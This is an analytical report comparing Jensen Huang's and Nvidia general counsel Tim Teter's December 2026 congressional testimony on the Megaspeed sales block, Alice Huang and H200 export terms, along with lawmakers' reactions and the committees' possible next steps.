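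### When he learned of the Megaspeed block

Teter gave his sworn interview on December 2, and the committees published the 183-page transcript on December 7. It conflicts most sharply with Huang's testimony over Nvidia's 2025 decision to stop selling to Megaspeed. Teter testified that he told Huang "right away". Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." The day before Teter's interview, Huang had told the committees, "I didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact," and "Nobody asked me."

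The two accounts appear to contradict each other. Huang's answer is also riskier for him than saying he did not recall, because it is a definite statement about what happened in 2025. A search for "I do not recall" and "I don't know" would miss his answer.

Some of the conflict may come from confusion over dates. The Justice and Commerce departments say Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and Nvidia has also said it stopped selling that month. Teter swore that he ordered the block in October. He testified that Nvidia had not given the government the June date, and suggested that officials might have "read it in the reporting". If Huang had June in mind and Teter told him in October, "quite a bit later" could be an honest description of the gap. Nvidia may also have acted in two steps, since Teter said only that he was sure about October. Confusion over dates would not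 explain Huang's statement that "Nobody asked me", because Teter says he put the decision to Huang and Huang agreed.

Huang also had reason to remember October 2025. That month, The New York Times published its investigation of Megaspeed, which mentioned that he had been socialising with Alice Huang. It would be strange for him to forget that his chief lawyer had cut Megaspeed off at about the same time.

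Huang gave the committees two reasons why his staff might not have told him. Megaspeed was a small customer by then, he said, and "nobody knew about my personal relationship with Alice". Megaspeed was small only by Nvidia's standards. It reportedly imported $787 million of Nvidia chips that November, which would be less than 1% of Nvidia's annual sales. Huang may well be right that nobody knew about the relationship, but that explains only why Teter would have seen no personal reason to inform him, and Teter says he informed him anyway.

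Teter's account has some credibility because he was contradicting a chief executive who had returned to the job nine days earlier, which few employees would do lightly. But he also had reason to show that the decision was not his alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) records that he had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believes Huang withheld information from him. An email or calendar entry from October 2025 would be stronger evidence than either man's account.

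Teter's evidence on the reason for the block supports what Huang later told the Senate on December 3, when he described boxes that Nvidia's staff could not look inside. Nvidia had sent people to check Megaspeed's facilities in Malaysia. Teter said they reported that Megaspeed would not let them open crates because the Malaysian government was supposedly conducting its own inspection. "Let's block them," Teter decided. His evidence makes Huang's House answer, that he did not recall the reason, harder to accept, because a lawyer who recommends cutting off a customer would normally say why.

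Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about a sales block. It is unclear whether he meant the October 2025 block on Megaspeed or a wider one, in place since November, on companies associated with Alice Huang. If he meant the Megaspeed block, a server maker could have kept supplying the company without knowing that Nvidia objected, which would explain how Blackwell chips reached Megaspeed in Malaysia a month later. Any assurance from Jensen Huang that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed would also mean less, because the chips could keep arriving through other sellers.

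### What he did for Alice Huang

Huang testified that Alice Huang contacted him after the Singapore authorities had questioned her, and that he then spoke to Teter. Teter's account supports this and adds detail. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, Teter learned by email in 2025 of a meeting about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang. The attendees were Jensen Huang, Alice Huang, a Megaspeed lawyer, and two senior Nvidia executives, Raymond Teh and Jay Puri. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".

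He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, "probably" within days. He then described Nvidia's "strange issue" to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary, who referred him to the department's export enforcement officials. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an "ongoing investigation". Nvidia therefore seems to have learned little, and this account contains no sign that the department did Megaspeed a favour.

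A questioner asked whether Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang. Teter said that one "must consider the possibility". This falls well short of an accusation. Nvidia had a business reason to ask, since a criminal case against a customer worth billions of dollars could affect its own sales and legal position. But Huang knew something about the request that Teter apparently did not, which was that the chief executive was having an affair with the person who would benefit. That may be part of what Teter thinks Huang kept from him.

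The meeting also bears on Huang's claim that he did not recall the details of his talks with Teter about Megaspeed. He might forget a passing remark to a lawyer, but a meeting with two of his senior executives and another company's lawyer about a foreign government's investigation would be much harder to forget. There is also an email about the meeting, so the committees need not rely on anyone's memory.

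Jensen Huang said that Nvidia sales staff brought Alice Huang to his hotel during the May 2026 visit to Beijing, and that she shared ideas there on how Nvidia could present itself better to job seekers. Teter testified that she also approached a group of Nvidia employees on that trip and asked for a job in government affairs in China. She did not get it. CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says* (2026) reports a slightly different version from a House Democrat, who said Teter had testified that Alice Huang asked Jensen Huang himself.

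Her request for a job does not contradict Huang's testimony to the House that she never lobbied him on export controls or asked what he discussed with the president. But the job would have involved Nvidia's dealings with the Chinese government. If she asked Huang for it directly, his description of their conversation left out the part that would most interest a counterintelligence investigator.

Teter supported the fact that Huang took personal devices to China but distanced himself from Huang's judgement in doing so. "I don't know what Jensen was thinking," he said, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). *Nvidia's chief lawyer 'didn't know what Jensen Huang was thinking', transcript reveals* (Combs, 2026) reports several points on which Teter disagreed with his chief executive.

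### Compliance and inspections

Huang had described Teter as having "ultimate control" of export compliance. Teter called it a "team and companywide effort", but he acknowledged that the compliance department reported to the legal team he oversaw, so Huang was right about the reporting lines. Teter's qualification is also fair, because a salesperson who knows a customer's business may spot a problem long before a lawyer does. But their differing answers make it hard to say who would have been responsible for stopping a bad sale.

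Huang told the committees that Nvidia's site visits had found no evidence to support the smuggling claims. Teter qualified this, saying that Nvidia had not physically checked every processor at Megaspeed and could not rule out small-scale diversion or diversion after a visit.

According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips is about 0.3% of the 17,544 that Megaspeed reportedly imported that November, and a hurried inventory could easily miss that many. They would still be worth more than $2 million, since the records of those imports imply a price of about $45,000 each. A smuggler who took 50 at a time from many buyers could supply a useful amount of computing power.

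Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026) reports that the first concern Teter recalled hearing about diversion to China "probably" involved Supermicro, the server maker, and that he tentatively dated it to 2025. He did not think it was the $510 million case prosecutors later brought. Nvidia blocked several proposed deals involving Supermicro after looking into who would receive the servers.

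This could undermine Huang's public claim in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but only if the concern arose before he made the claim and had reached him by then. Teter's answer does not establish either. Nvidia also knew that the Commerce Department had carried out checks on chips already shipped to Megaspeed in late 2024. Those checks were a reason to be less categorical, although they were not evidence of diversion. The blocked deals count in Nvidia's favour because they show that its staff sometimes refused business over doubts about the final buyer.

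### The H200 terms

Huang consistently said that the government sets the rules on China and Nvidia follows them. Teter's testimony qualifies this by showing that Nvidia conveyed its Chinese customers' views to officials while they were settling the rules.

Teter said that around early 2026, Kessler sent him the government's proposed security conditions for H200 sales. Teter shared them with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and they sent back edits. He combined the edits into a single position and then, at Kessler's request, joined a call between US government agencies to present it.

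The House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary puts this under a heading that says Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. That goes further than the evidence, which doesn't show that the government adopted any of their edits. Officials often ask an industry whether a proposed rule is workable, and a condition that no buyer could meet would have stopped sales the president had decided to allow. Kessler also asked for the help. The arrangement is still odd, since the conditions were meant to restrain the companies that were editing them. Huang also said that he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's chips and would defer to the government, yet his company was advising the government on how to guard against those uses.

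Teter confirmed that Chinese customers also asked Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, as go-betweens for H200 sales. When a questioner raised reports that the firms might be fronts for smuggling, Teter wondered whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The government allowed H200 sales only to vetted customers, and the vetting is pointless if the chips can then move to an unvetted one. Diversion within China might not matter for a chip that any Chinese buyer could lawfully have.

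Huang said he had negotiated the government's share with Trump, who started at 50% and settled on 25%. Teter described the discussion differently. In his account, which Gooding quotes, the president was "casting around", asking what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25%, and Huang explained the commercial effects. Teter may have been describing a different conversation, or he may have preferred a lawyer's version of the same one, since explaining the effects of a fee is legally safer for a chief executive than haggling over it. He testified that the Export Control Reform Act does not allow a fee in return for an export licence and that the Constitution forbids export fees.

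Trump's administration expected 15% of the revenue from the earlier H20 chip, but Teter said he told officials that Nvidia would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute". News reports treated the 15% as a deal that Nvidia had accepted, but Nvidia shipped few of the chips and paid nothing on them.

Teter was less helpful on the White House's message to witnesses. Huang's lawyer had described the email he received as "guidance", with no instruction to withhold anything. Teter understood that his lawyers had received "an instruction relating to executive privilege", but he had not read it and said it did not restrict his answers. The two men may have been describing similar messages in different words, so their accounts don't necessarily contradict each other.

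PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026) reports that Nvidia accepted unpublished conditions from Chinese regulators to win their approval of an acquisition. The Select Committee on the CCP identifies the acquired company as Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment that Nvidia bought in 2020. Regulators in many countries keep the commercial terms of a merger approval confidential. The conditions do not contradict Huang's testimony that Chinese officials never asked him to oppose export controls, but the committees would need the text of the conditions to know whether any concerned Nvidia's supply of chips to China.

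### What changed at the Senate hearing

When Huang testified in public on December 3, he was more definite about several things than he had been in his House testimony two days earlier. He could now explain the Megaspeed block, and he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. In the House testimony he had only declined to deny the smuggling reports, so the two statements don't contradict each other.

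The dates he gave for his relationship with Alice Huang also changed. He told the House that the physical relationship began in 2024 and that he believed it had ended in 2025. The Associated Press reports that he told senators it lasted from late 2024 into early 2026. The end dates conflict, although he gave the first only as his belief.

The difference of a few months matters because important events happened in that time. A relationship that ended before the winter of 2025 would have been over when Trump announced the H200 decision on December 8. One that lasted into 2026 would have continued through that decision and come close to Huang's appointment as a presidential adviser in March. By the later date, Nvidia had also blocked her company. The correction hurt him, which suggests he was trying to be accurate. It also shows that on December 1 he was mistaken about something that had happened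 less than a year before.

According to Fortune, Huang gave a third date, mid-2026, for the end of all contact with her, after Teter "told me that it's best that we cut all interactions with her". This is compatible with the other dates if they met less often, or only as friends, after the physical relationship ended. But Fortune places the advice before the Beijing hotel meeting, which would mean that Huang met her after his own lawyer had advised against it. The meeting was in May, which is early for "mid-2026", so the advice may have come afterwards. Teter could say when he gave it and why. Megaspeed's legal troubles would have been reason enough, even if Teter knew nothing about the affair.

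Huang understandably wanted to be more precise in the second session. He had had two days to check with colleagues and lawyers, and he would have known which of his answers had gone badly. His improvement weakens the idea that his memory is simply poor, because they had two weeks' notice before Tuesday's session, and he or his lawyers could have found out beforehand whatever he learned by Thursday.

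### Nvidia's filing of December 4

On Friday, December 4, shortly before the House committees released Huang's transcript, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report would be late. Three days earlier, its finance chief, Colette Kress, had told investors she still expected to file on time. The delay was due to material weaknesses, which are flaws in a company's financial controls serious enough that a significant error in its accounts could go undetected.

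Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, quotes Nvidia's admission in the filing that senior management "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Nvidia's leaders had not reported their relationships as company policy required. Staff had also failed to tell the right people the outcomes of earlier reports about a former executive officer, and the policy did not say when they had to.

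The filing supports Huang on one narrow point. He told the House that nobody knew about his relationship with Alice Huang, and the filing states that senior managers kept relationships to themselves. It also lends a little support to his professed ignorance, because a company that fails to escalate reports about its own executives may fail to escalate other bad news. But the filing puts much of the blame on top executives. An executive who hides a conflict of interest makes it harder for his staff to recognise which customers need a closer look, so their silence does not fully excuse him.

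Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no resulting errors in its published financial statements. But investors can no longer rely on the company's January assessment of its controls or on its auditor's opinion of them. Financial controls are separate from export compliance, so weaknesses in them don't prove that export compliance failed.

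The filing bears more directly on his statement that he believed Nvidia had followed the export laws. Nvidia is re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" to see whether they complied with US rules. The review does not establish a violation, and Huang testified only to what he believed. Still, three days after he testified, Nvidia was not prepared to give investors the same assurance about those shipments.

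Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that the board's investigation began with whether Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang broke the law or company policy, and now also covers possible breaches of export controls. The directors' lawyers are also looking at Puri, Nvidia's former sales chief, and his relationship with a former sales leader at Supermicro. Puri attended the meeting about Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang, so he is one of the few people who could say what Jensen Huang knew about Megaspeed in 2025.

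Nvidia also said it was reconsidering its disclosures to investors in light of that week's congressional testimony by Huang and Teter. It did not say which answers prompted this. The conflict over the Megaspeed block would be an obvious candidate, since the date the company gave publicly for ending those sales and the date its general counsel gave under oath are four months apart.

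## How both parties, the White House and Nvidia reacted

Republicans and Democrats were both dissatisfied with Jensen Huang's answers in the December 1 interview, but they differed over who else was to blame. The Republican chairmen talked mostly about Huang's judgement and Chinese espionage. The two ranking Democrats also wanted the Trump administration to explain why it had allowed Nvidia's chip sales to China and helped Huang get his job back.

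### The evening of December 1

Brian Mast, the chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said the phrases he had heard most were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". Curi reports that Mast went further, saying Huang answered most questions that way. That is doubtful, because his committee later counted 260 such phrases, which would be a majority only if Huang faced no more than about two questions per page of transcript.

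John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China, was harsher about what Huang claimed not to know. He told reporters that Huang's "national security credibility has taken a serious hit," according to The Straits Times. His written statement, *Moolenaar* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), calls Huang "very naive" about China. Moolenaar said Huang had claimed not to know about the Chinese government's treatment of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, or about its espionage and influence efforts in Taiwan, which Huang had visited dozens of times.

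In the same statement, Moolenaar said he "had a hard time believing" Huang's claim to be oblivious to Chinese spying. This is a different complaint from naivety, which would mean that Huang answered truthfully but knew little. Moolenaar's disbelief implies that Huang knew more than he admitted. A good FBI briefing could help only if Huang was naive.

Moolenaar had also formed part of his judgment before hearing any testimony. On November 12, the day Huang resigned, he called on Nvidia to "appoint leadership that makes national security its top priority", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026). After the interview he concluded that the company "does not take national security considerations seriously". But he gave Huang some credit, saying he had dropped his old argument that chip smuggling was "fake news" and was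 softening his opposition to legislation against it.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Foreign Affairs, said he still had many questions about how Nvidia complied with export controls. Most of his statement, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, was about the government. He asked why the administration had not told Nvidia about its security concerns, vetted and rejected applications to sell H200s, or adopted new rules against smuggling. The last complaint is a little unfair, because the administration had tightened the rules on renting out chips two weeks earlier, though that is a separate issue from smuggling. Meeks also objected that the White House had reminded Huang to be "thoughtful" in his answers. He welcomed Huang's promise to come back and to make other Nvidia employees available.

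Meeks gave two versions of Huang's most important concession. In writing, he said Huang had agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. In spoken remarks reported by the Straits Times, he said Huang knew advanced AI chips had reached China but did not say they were Nvidia's. The spoken version is closer to the Republicans' summary. Huang cleared up whether the chips were Nvidia's when he testified to the Senate two days later.

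Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on China, said on CNN that night that the biggest thing he had learned was that Vice President JD Vance had phoned Nvidia's board to get Huang reinstated (Lotz, 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*). Vance "has a lot to answer for", he said. Stanciuc (2026), in *Khanna says Vance ‘has a lot to answer for’ after Huang’s testimony*, points out that the press had already described Vance's role, so the news was that Huang had confirmed it under oath. Trump had been open about his own part, telling CNBC on the day of the reinstatement that he had been "speaking to the board directly and indirectly".

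Khanna left out that Huang had relayed Vance's offer to the directors. Vance may well have called the board afterwards, but Khanna made the rescue sound entirely like the White House's doing, when Huang had helped arrange it.

### Where the parties differed

None of the chairmen's written statements about the two interviews mentions Vance, the $25 million ballroom gift or the White House's message to Huang's lawyers. Meeks's statement doesn't mention Alice Huang, the devices in Shanghai or Huang's security clearance, so someone who read only one party's account would have missed about half of what the interview covered.

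In their statement of December 7, the Republican chairmen faulted Nvidia for helping Chinese companies such as Alibaba negotiate the H200 security conditions. They did not fault the Commerce Department, although Jeffrey Kessler, one of its under secretaries, had asked for the help.

Party loyalty can't fully explain this, because Moolenaar had objected in writing when Trump first allowed H200 sales in December 2025. He may have thought criticising the company would get him further with a Republican administration. Other Republicans criticised the president more bluntly. ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) links to a report from November 29 in which a House Republican said it was not appropriate for Trump to intervene to get Huang reinstated. Lotz writes that the intervention angered some of Trump's usual supporters as well as his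 opponents.

Democrats had their own reasons to focus on the administration. They take control of the House in January, and Meeks is in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee. "This is only the beginning," he said on December 2, according to ABC News. As chairman, he would have the power to investigate the questions he has raised about the White House.

Still, the two parties' complaints are largely compatible. If Huang was as naive about Chinese intelligence as Moolenaar says, the officials who suspected Alice Huang and did not warn him share the blame for what followed. Otherwise, the administration vouched for a man who was misleading Congress.

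### After the transcript came out

The chairmen released the transcript on December 4 with a joint statement. They accused Huang of "willful blindness" and expressed "serious concerns about his inability to recall basic facts" about his own company. They also wrote that nobody could question his brilliance.

Two days later Moolenaar went further, saying in an interview that Huang "certainly didn't tell us the whole truth" (ABC News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'certainly didn't tell us the whole truth'*, 2026). He said there were "definitely discrepancies" between Huang's answers to the House and to the Senate, and called his comments "not credible". By then Moolenaar seemed to disbelieve Huang rather than think him naive.

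Huang's accounts did differ, but some of the discrepancies arose because he told the Senate more than he had told the House. The later end date he gave for the affair did not help him.

Moolenaar also said he believed the affair had compromised national security, but his explanation supports only the weaker claim that it created a risk. He said such a relationship "could compromise" a person and expose him to blackmail, and he did not claim that Alice Huang was "totally motivated by spying". That risk is a good reason to worry about the affair, but no public evidence shows that anyone blackmailed Jensen Huang or obtained a secret from him.

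The committees' summaries and captions need similar care. Besides the one about the devices in Shanghai, two of them changed within days:

- On smuggling, the House Foreign Affairs Committee wrote on December 1 that Huang had seen reports of it and did not deny it. In its December 4 list, he "admits there is evidence" of it. The second version is stronger, and by then he had made his plainer admission to the Senate.
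- On Taiwan, Moolenaar first said Huang had never heard about Chinese espionage and influence efforts when he met business leaders there. The Select Committee on the CCP later captioned the passage as a claim never to have "spoken about" Chinese espionage in Taiwan. It is much easier to believe that a chip executive never discussed the subject than that he never heard of it.

The Foreign Affairs Committee also stressed that Huang had had 27 days to prepare. That count starts at about the time of the chairmen's first letter, which asked for a briefing on a different date. Huang agreed to the December 1 interview only in mid-November, and he was out of his job for eleven of the 27 days, when he may not have been able to look at Nvidia's records. Even so, he was back at the company for a week before he testified, which was long enough to find out why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

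The committee published its first summary at 9:35 p.m. on December 1, about when the interview ended, so its staff presumably drafted much of it while Huang was still answering questions. Haste would explain some of the overstatement, but the transcript is still the more reliable source where it differs from these documents.

### Whether "willful blindness" alleges an offence

Mast first used the phrase conditionally, telling reporters that if Huang had truthfully said that he did not know, "then there is absolutely a willful blindness" to how Nvidia's chips affect national security and military power. Mast was suggesting that Huang had either lied under oath or chosen not to know. A third possibility is that Huang left these matters to other people.

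Mast had tried to rule out this excuse during the interview by asking Huang whether "the buck stops with you" as chief executive. Huang replied, "I guess so. Yes sir," according to the Associated Press. But a chief executive can accept responsibility for a company's mistakes without admitting that he avoided learning about them.

In their joint statement of December 4, the chairmen dropped Mast's "if" and changed the subject of Huang's alleged blindness to "his role in our national security". The legal test for wilful blindness concerns a particular fact, not a role. The chairmen did not name a fact that Huang had avoided, a step he had taken to avoid it or a law he had broken.

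The phrase is therefore a political judgement that Huang should have taken far more interest in who wanted his chips and why. There is a good case for that, because he ran a company whose products the US government restricts for security reasons, held a clearance and took his own phone and computer to China, yet said he was unaware of the FBI's public warnings about Chinese spying. "Willful" is harder to support, since Moolenaar's "very naive" describes someone who failed to see a danger rather than someone who refused to look.

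The chairmen came closest to alleging misconduct on December 7, when they released Teter's transcript. They praised his "candor", plainly contrasting him with his boss. They also said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had maintained basic systems for complying with export controls, and whether Huang had been having the company "take improper actions on behalf of Megaspeed and Alice Huang", in the Select Committee on the CCP's text. They raised these as questions, not accusations, and "improper" need not mean illegal. Of the lawmakers who questioned Huang that week, Senator Elizabeth Warren was the one who raised a criminal referral, over his Senate testimony.

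### The White House

Neither the White House nor Vance's office responded when Lotz asked about Khanna's account. Trump spoke to reporters on the morning of December 4, several hours before the committees released the transcript. He said Huang had "made a mistake" and apologised for it, and that he hoped Huang could "get back to work". He added, "I hope that they can get everything out, we can learn something."

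The president defended Huang but not Huang's answers, which the public could not yet read. The president's remark about getting everything out could be taken as mild support for the inquiry, although the White House had asked Huang to be careful about what he disclosed.

Trump had defended Huang more fully to CNBC on November 23, according to *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO*. He said Huang had shown "bad judgment" but "did nothing wrong", and that America has to "protect our geniuses". He added that China's president, Xi Jinping, had called Huang the most brilliant person in his business. Xi's praise is an odd thing to cite to lawmakers who are worried about how badly Beijing wants Nvidia's technology. The chairmen also praised Huang's talent, but it has little bearing on whether he told them everything he knew.

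The administration's assurances are also hard to reconcile with each other. *What Jensen Huang told Nvidia event after 12-hour testimony to congress* (Gooding, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche and other officials had said no investigation of Huang was under way. If Trump's "very thorough investigation" took place, it must have ended already, and by Huang's account nobody questioned him. Meeks said the president's "exoneration" did "not seem to be in place".

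### Nvidia and Huang

When Huang returned in November, he told Nvidia's staff that he was "terribly sorry," Stanciuc (2026) reported in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back*. The day after the House interview, he told the audience at the company's conference in Washington, "I was gone for a couple weeks. Sorry about that." Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, was there for a panel discussion with him.

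At the conference, Huang said that Nvidia needed to spend more time in Washington and that national security was "at the core" of its dealings with the government. This was a conciliatory answer to Moolenaar's charge that the company did not take national security seriously, but it was less convincing because Huang had told the committees a day earlier how little he knew about the subject.

CBS News reported that Huang had met privately with a Democrat from the House Intelligence Committee, angering a Republican chairman.

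In his prepared statement for the Senate on December 3, Huang said Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China. He also promised to "get to the bottom of" the affair, according to CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). That promise was the most useful part of his response because it addressed the chairmen's complaint about how little he knew.

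Nvidia itself took the week's testimony seriously enough to start reconsidering its disclosures to investors.

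## How the congressional investigation could continue

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, 2026. Senators from both parties also want to question Nvidia's directors and have experts examine Jensen Huang's devices. Huang has promised to return to the House, which Democrats will control from January.

### Howard Lutnick on December 17

In mid-November the Senate committee asked Huang and Lutnick to testify or face subpoenas, according to Pringle (2026) in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*. Lutnick pulled out of a December 10 hearing, then accepted a later date after the chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him. The new session was originally planned as a closed, transcribed interview, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*.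 It will probably be public. Lutnick posted that night, "You guys want a public hearing? I have nothing to hide," as quoted by Shalev (2026) in *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia*.

Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, wanted more than a promise, so during Huang's hearing on December 3 he asked the committee to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick withdrew again. The members agreed by voice vote with no audible opposition, so Scott can issue one without asking them again, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). Trump called the vote "somewhat insulting" but added, "Let them issue the subpoena."

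Lutnick will have to explain why the Commerce Department, which began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, did not blacklist it until November 23, 2026. According to *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the Treasury, State and Defense departments had urged Commerce for months to act. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since at least June 2025, when officials inspected its premises.

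Senators also want to know whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation of Megaspeed. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for export controls, had referred him to the department's enforcement officials. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorised the contact beforehand and had later told the investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book". Emails from August 2025, when Teter reportedly approached the investigators, could show which account is more accurate. Teter said he did not believe he had encouraged the department to blacklist Megaspeed or discouraged it from doing so.

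Lotz and Pantazi also report that a highly classified memo about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang reached Lutnick. If he read it before his department approved H200 sales to Chinese firms, senators can ask whether it affected those decisions.

### The board, the devices and the documents

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas to Nvidia's directors. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, and Scott said they were open to subpoenaing the whole board. The directors could describe what Huang told them about Alice Huang and what the administration told them before they reinstated him. "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board," Huang told Ricketts, as quoted by Mollman and Feldman, adding that the directors had not asked until recently.

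The senators' request to examine his phone and computer is harder to carry out. Congress cannot get a search warrant, so Nvidia would have to hand over the devices voluntarily or under subpoena. Huang could ask a court to stop the company, as Trump did in 2019 when a House committee subpoenaed his accountants, Mazars. The devices probably also hold trade secrets and messages to lawyers. The simplest solution would be for Huang, Nvidia and the committee to agree on an outside examiner who would report only signs of intrusion and relevant messages.

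Scott said at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the affair. Investigators could use those records to check some of Huang's vaguer answers. He told the House that Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed came to "a few billion dollars", but Reuters found that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware covered by the export controls, according to AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026). Both figures could be right, because contracts can include undelivered or unpaid orders and Megaspeed may have bought some of the hardware from server makers. Invoices and delivery records would explain the difference.

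Some evidence will stay secret. *Face The Nation 12-06-2026* (Christopher, 2026) reproduces a CBS broadcast that mentioned a classified session planned for Thursday, December 10, but did not name the committee. Huang and Teter had also agreed in November to interviews with the House Intelligence Committee, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026). The Intelligence Committee did not take part on December 1.

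### What committees can do if a witness refuses

Committees usually start with a request and turn to compulsion only if it fails.

| Tool | Who must approve it | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Document request | The chairman, by letter | The recipient can refuse |
| Recall of a witness | The chairman, if the witness is willing | The witness can decline |
| Subpoena | In the House, usually the chairman alone; in the Senate, often a committee vote or the ranking member's consent | A valid legal privilege, or in the House the end of the Congress |
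| Contempt | The committee, then a majority of the full House or Senate | Prosecutors can decline to bring charges |
| Referral to the Justice Department | Nobody, since any member can send one | The department can ignore it |

A letter asking for documents has no legal force, but it puts the recipient on notice. Anyone who then destroys the documents to keep them from Congress risks an obstruction charge.

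Recalling Huang should be easy at first, because he agreed on December 1 to return. The committees would gain most by waiting until they have Nvidia's emails, including the one about his meeting with Alice Huang over Singapore's investigation. They could then question him about specific documents instead of asking again what he remembers. He could still invoke his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, but Nvidia could not, because that right doesn't extend to companies.

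A committee can overcome a Fifth Amendment refusal by granting immunity, which requires the votes of two-thirds of its members and a court order. Prosecutors then cannot use the testimony, or anything it leads them to, against the witness, which can ruin a criminal case. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The committees therefore have good reason to consult the Justice Department before offering immunity to anyone at Nvidia.

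Someone who receives a congressional subpoena usually cannot sue the committee to block it, as the Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975). He can comply, negotiate, or refuse and risk contempt. Contempt of Congress is a misdemeanour punishable by one to twelve months in prison. It covers people who defy a subpoena or, after receiving one, refuse to answer a relevant question. Huang has testified voluntarily so far, so he has not defied a subpoena, and saying "I do not recall" is not a refusal to answer.

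After a contempt vote, the presiding officer of the House or Senate sends the case to a federal prosecutor. The law requires the prosecutor to take it to a grand jury, but the Justice Department has long claimed the right to decide whether to prosecute. It prosecuted Trump's former advisers Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro for defying the House committee that investigated the January 6 attack on the Capitol, but declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff. A Senate contempt citation in this affair would go through Vice President JD Vance, who presides over the Senate and helped get Huang reinstated.

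Contempt would be an especially weak threat against Lutnick. When the president claims executive privilege, the Justice Department does not prosecute officials for withholding the information it covers. Trump has given no sign that he will claim privilege to keep Lutnick from testifying, but he could still claim it over particular conversations. Congress can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but that takes time. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office. Executive privilege does not cover the Nvidia directors' own deliberations, so the Senate could press them harder than Lutnick.

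A criminal referral is quicker because it needs no vote, though one signed by both parties' leaders would carry more weight than a letter from Warren alone. It could rely on the false-statements law, with Teter's conflicting account as an obvious starting point. A referral does not oblige prosecutors to open a case, and the president could pardon anyone they charged. But the usual deadline for federal charges is five years, so a future administration could bring a case over the December 1 testimony until December 2031.

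### The change of control in January

The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Mollman writes that Democrats will take control of both chambers. Gregory Meeks is in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which would let him issue the subpoenas he can now only request. He plans to call Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, according to ABC News.

Rubio could help Meeks because he raised the suspicions about Alice Huang with Trump in May 2026, so he knows at least part of what Trump had heard before helping Jensen Huang get his job back. Bessent also says Rubio's department was among those that wanted Megaspeed blacklisted sooner. Rubio would probably refuse to repeat his conversations with Trump, but he could say when his department first made its case to Commerce and how Commerce answered.

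In an interview on December 6, Meeks said Huang had also agreed to make Nvidia's records available to the committee next year (ABC News, *‘This is only the beginning’*, 2026). Meeks also wants to examine the government's 25% cut of H200 sales. According to Meeks, Teter objected to the original proposal as illegal, and the administration then wrote a regulation to authorise the payment. Huang says the result is "not a revenue share". The inquiry will have to compete for the committee's time, because Meeks said ending the war in Iran was his top priority.

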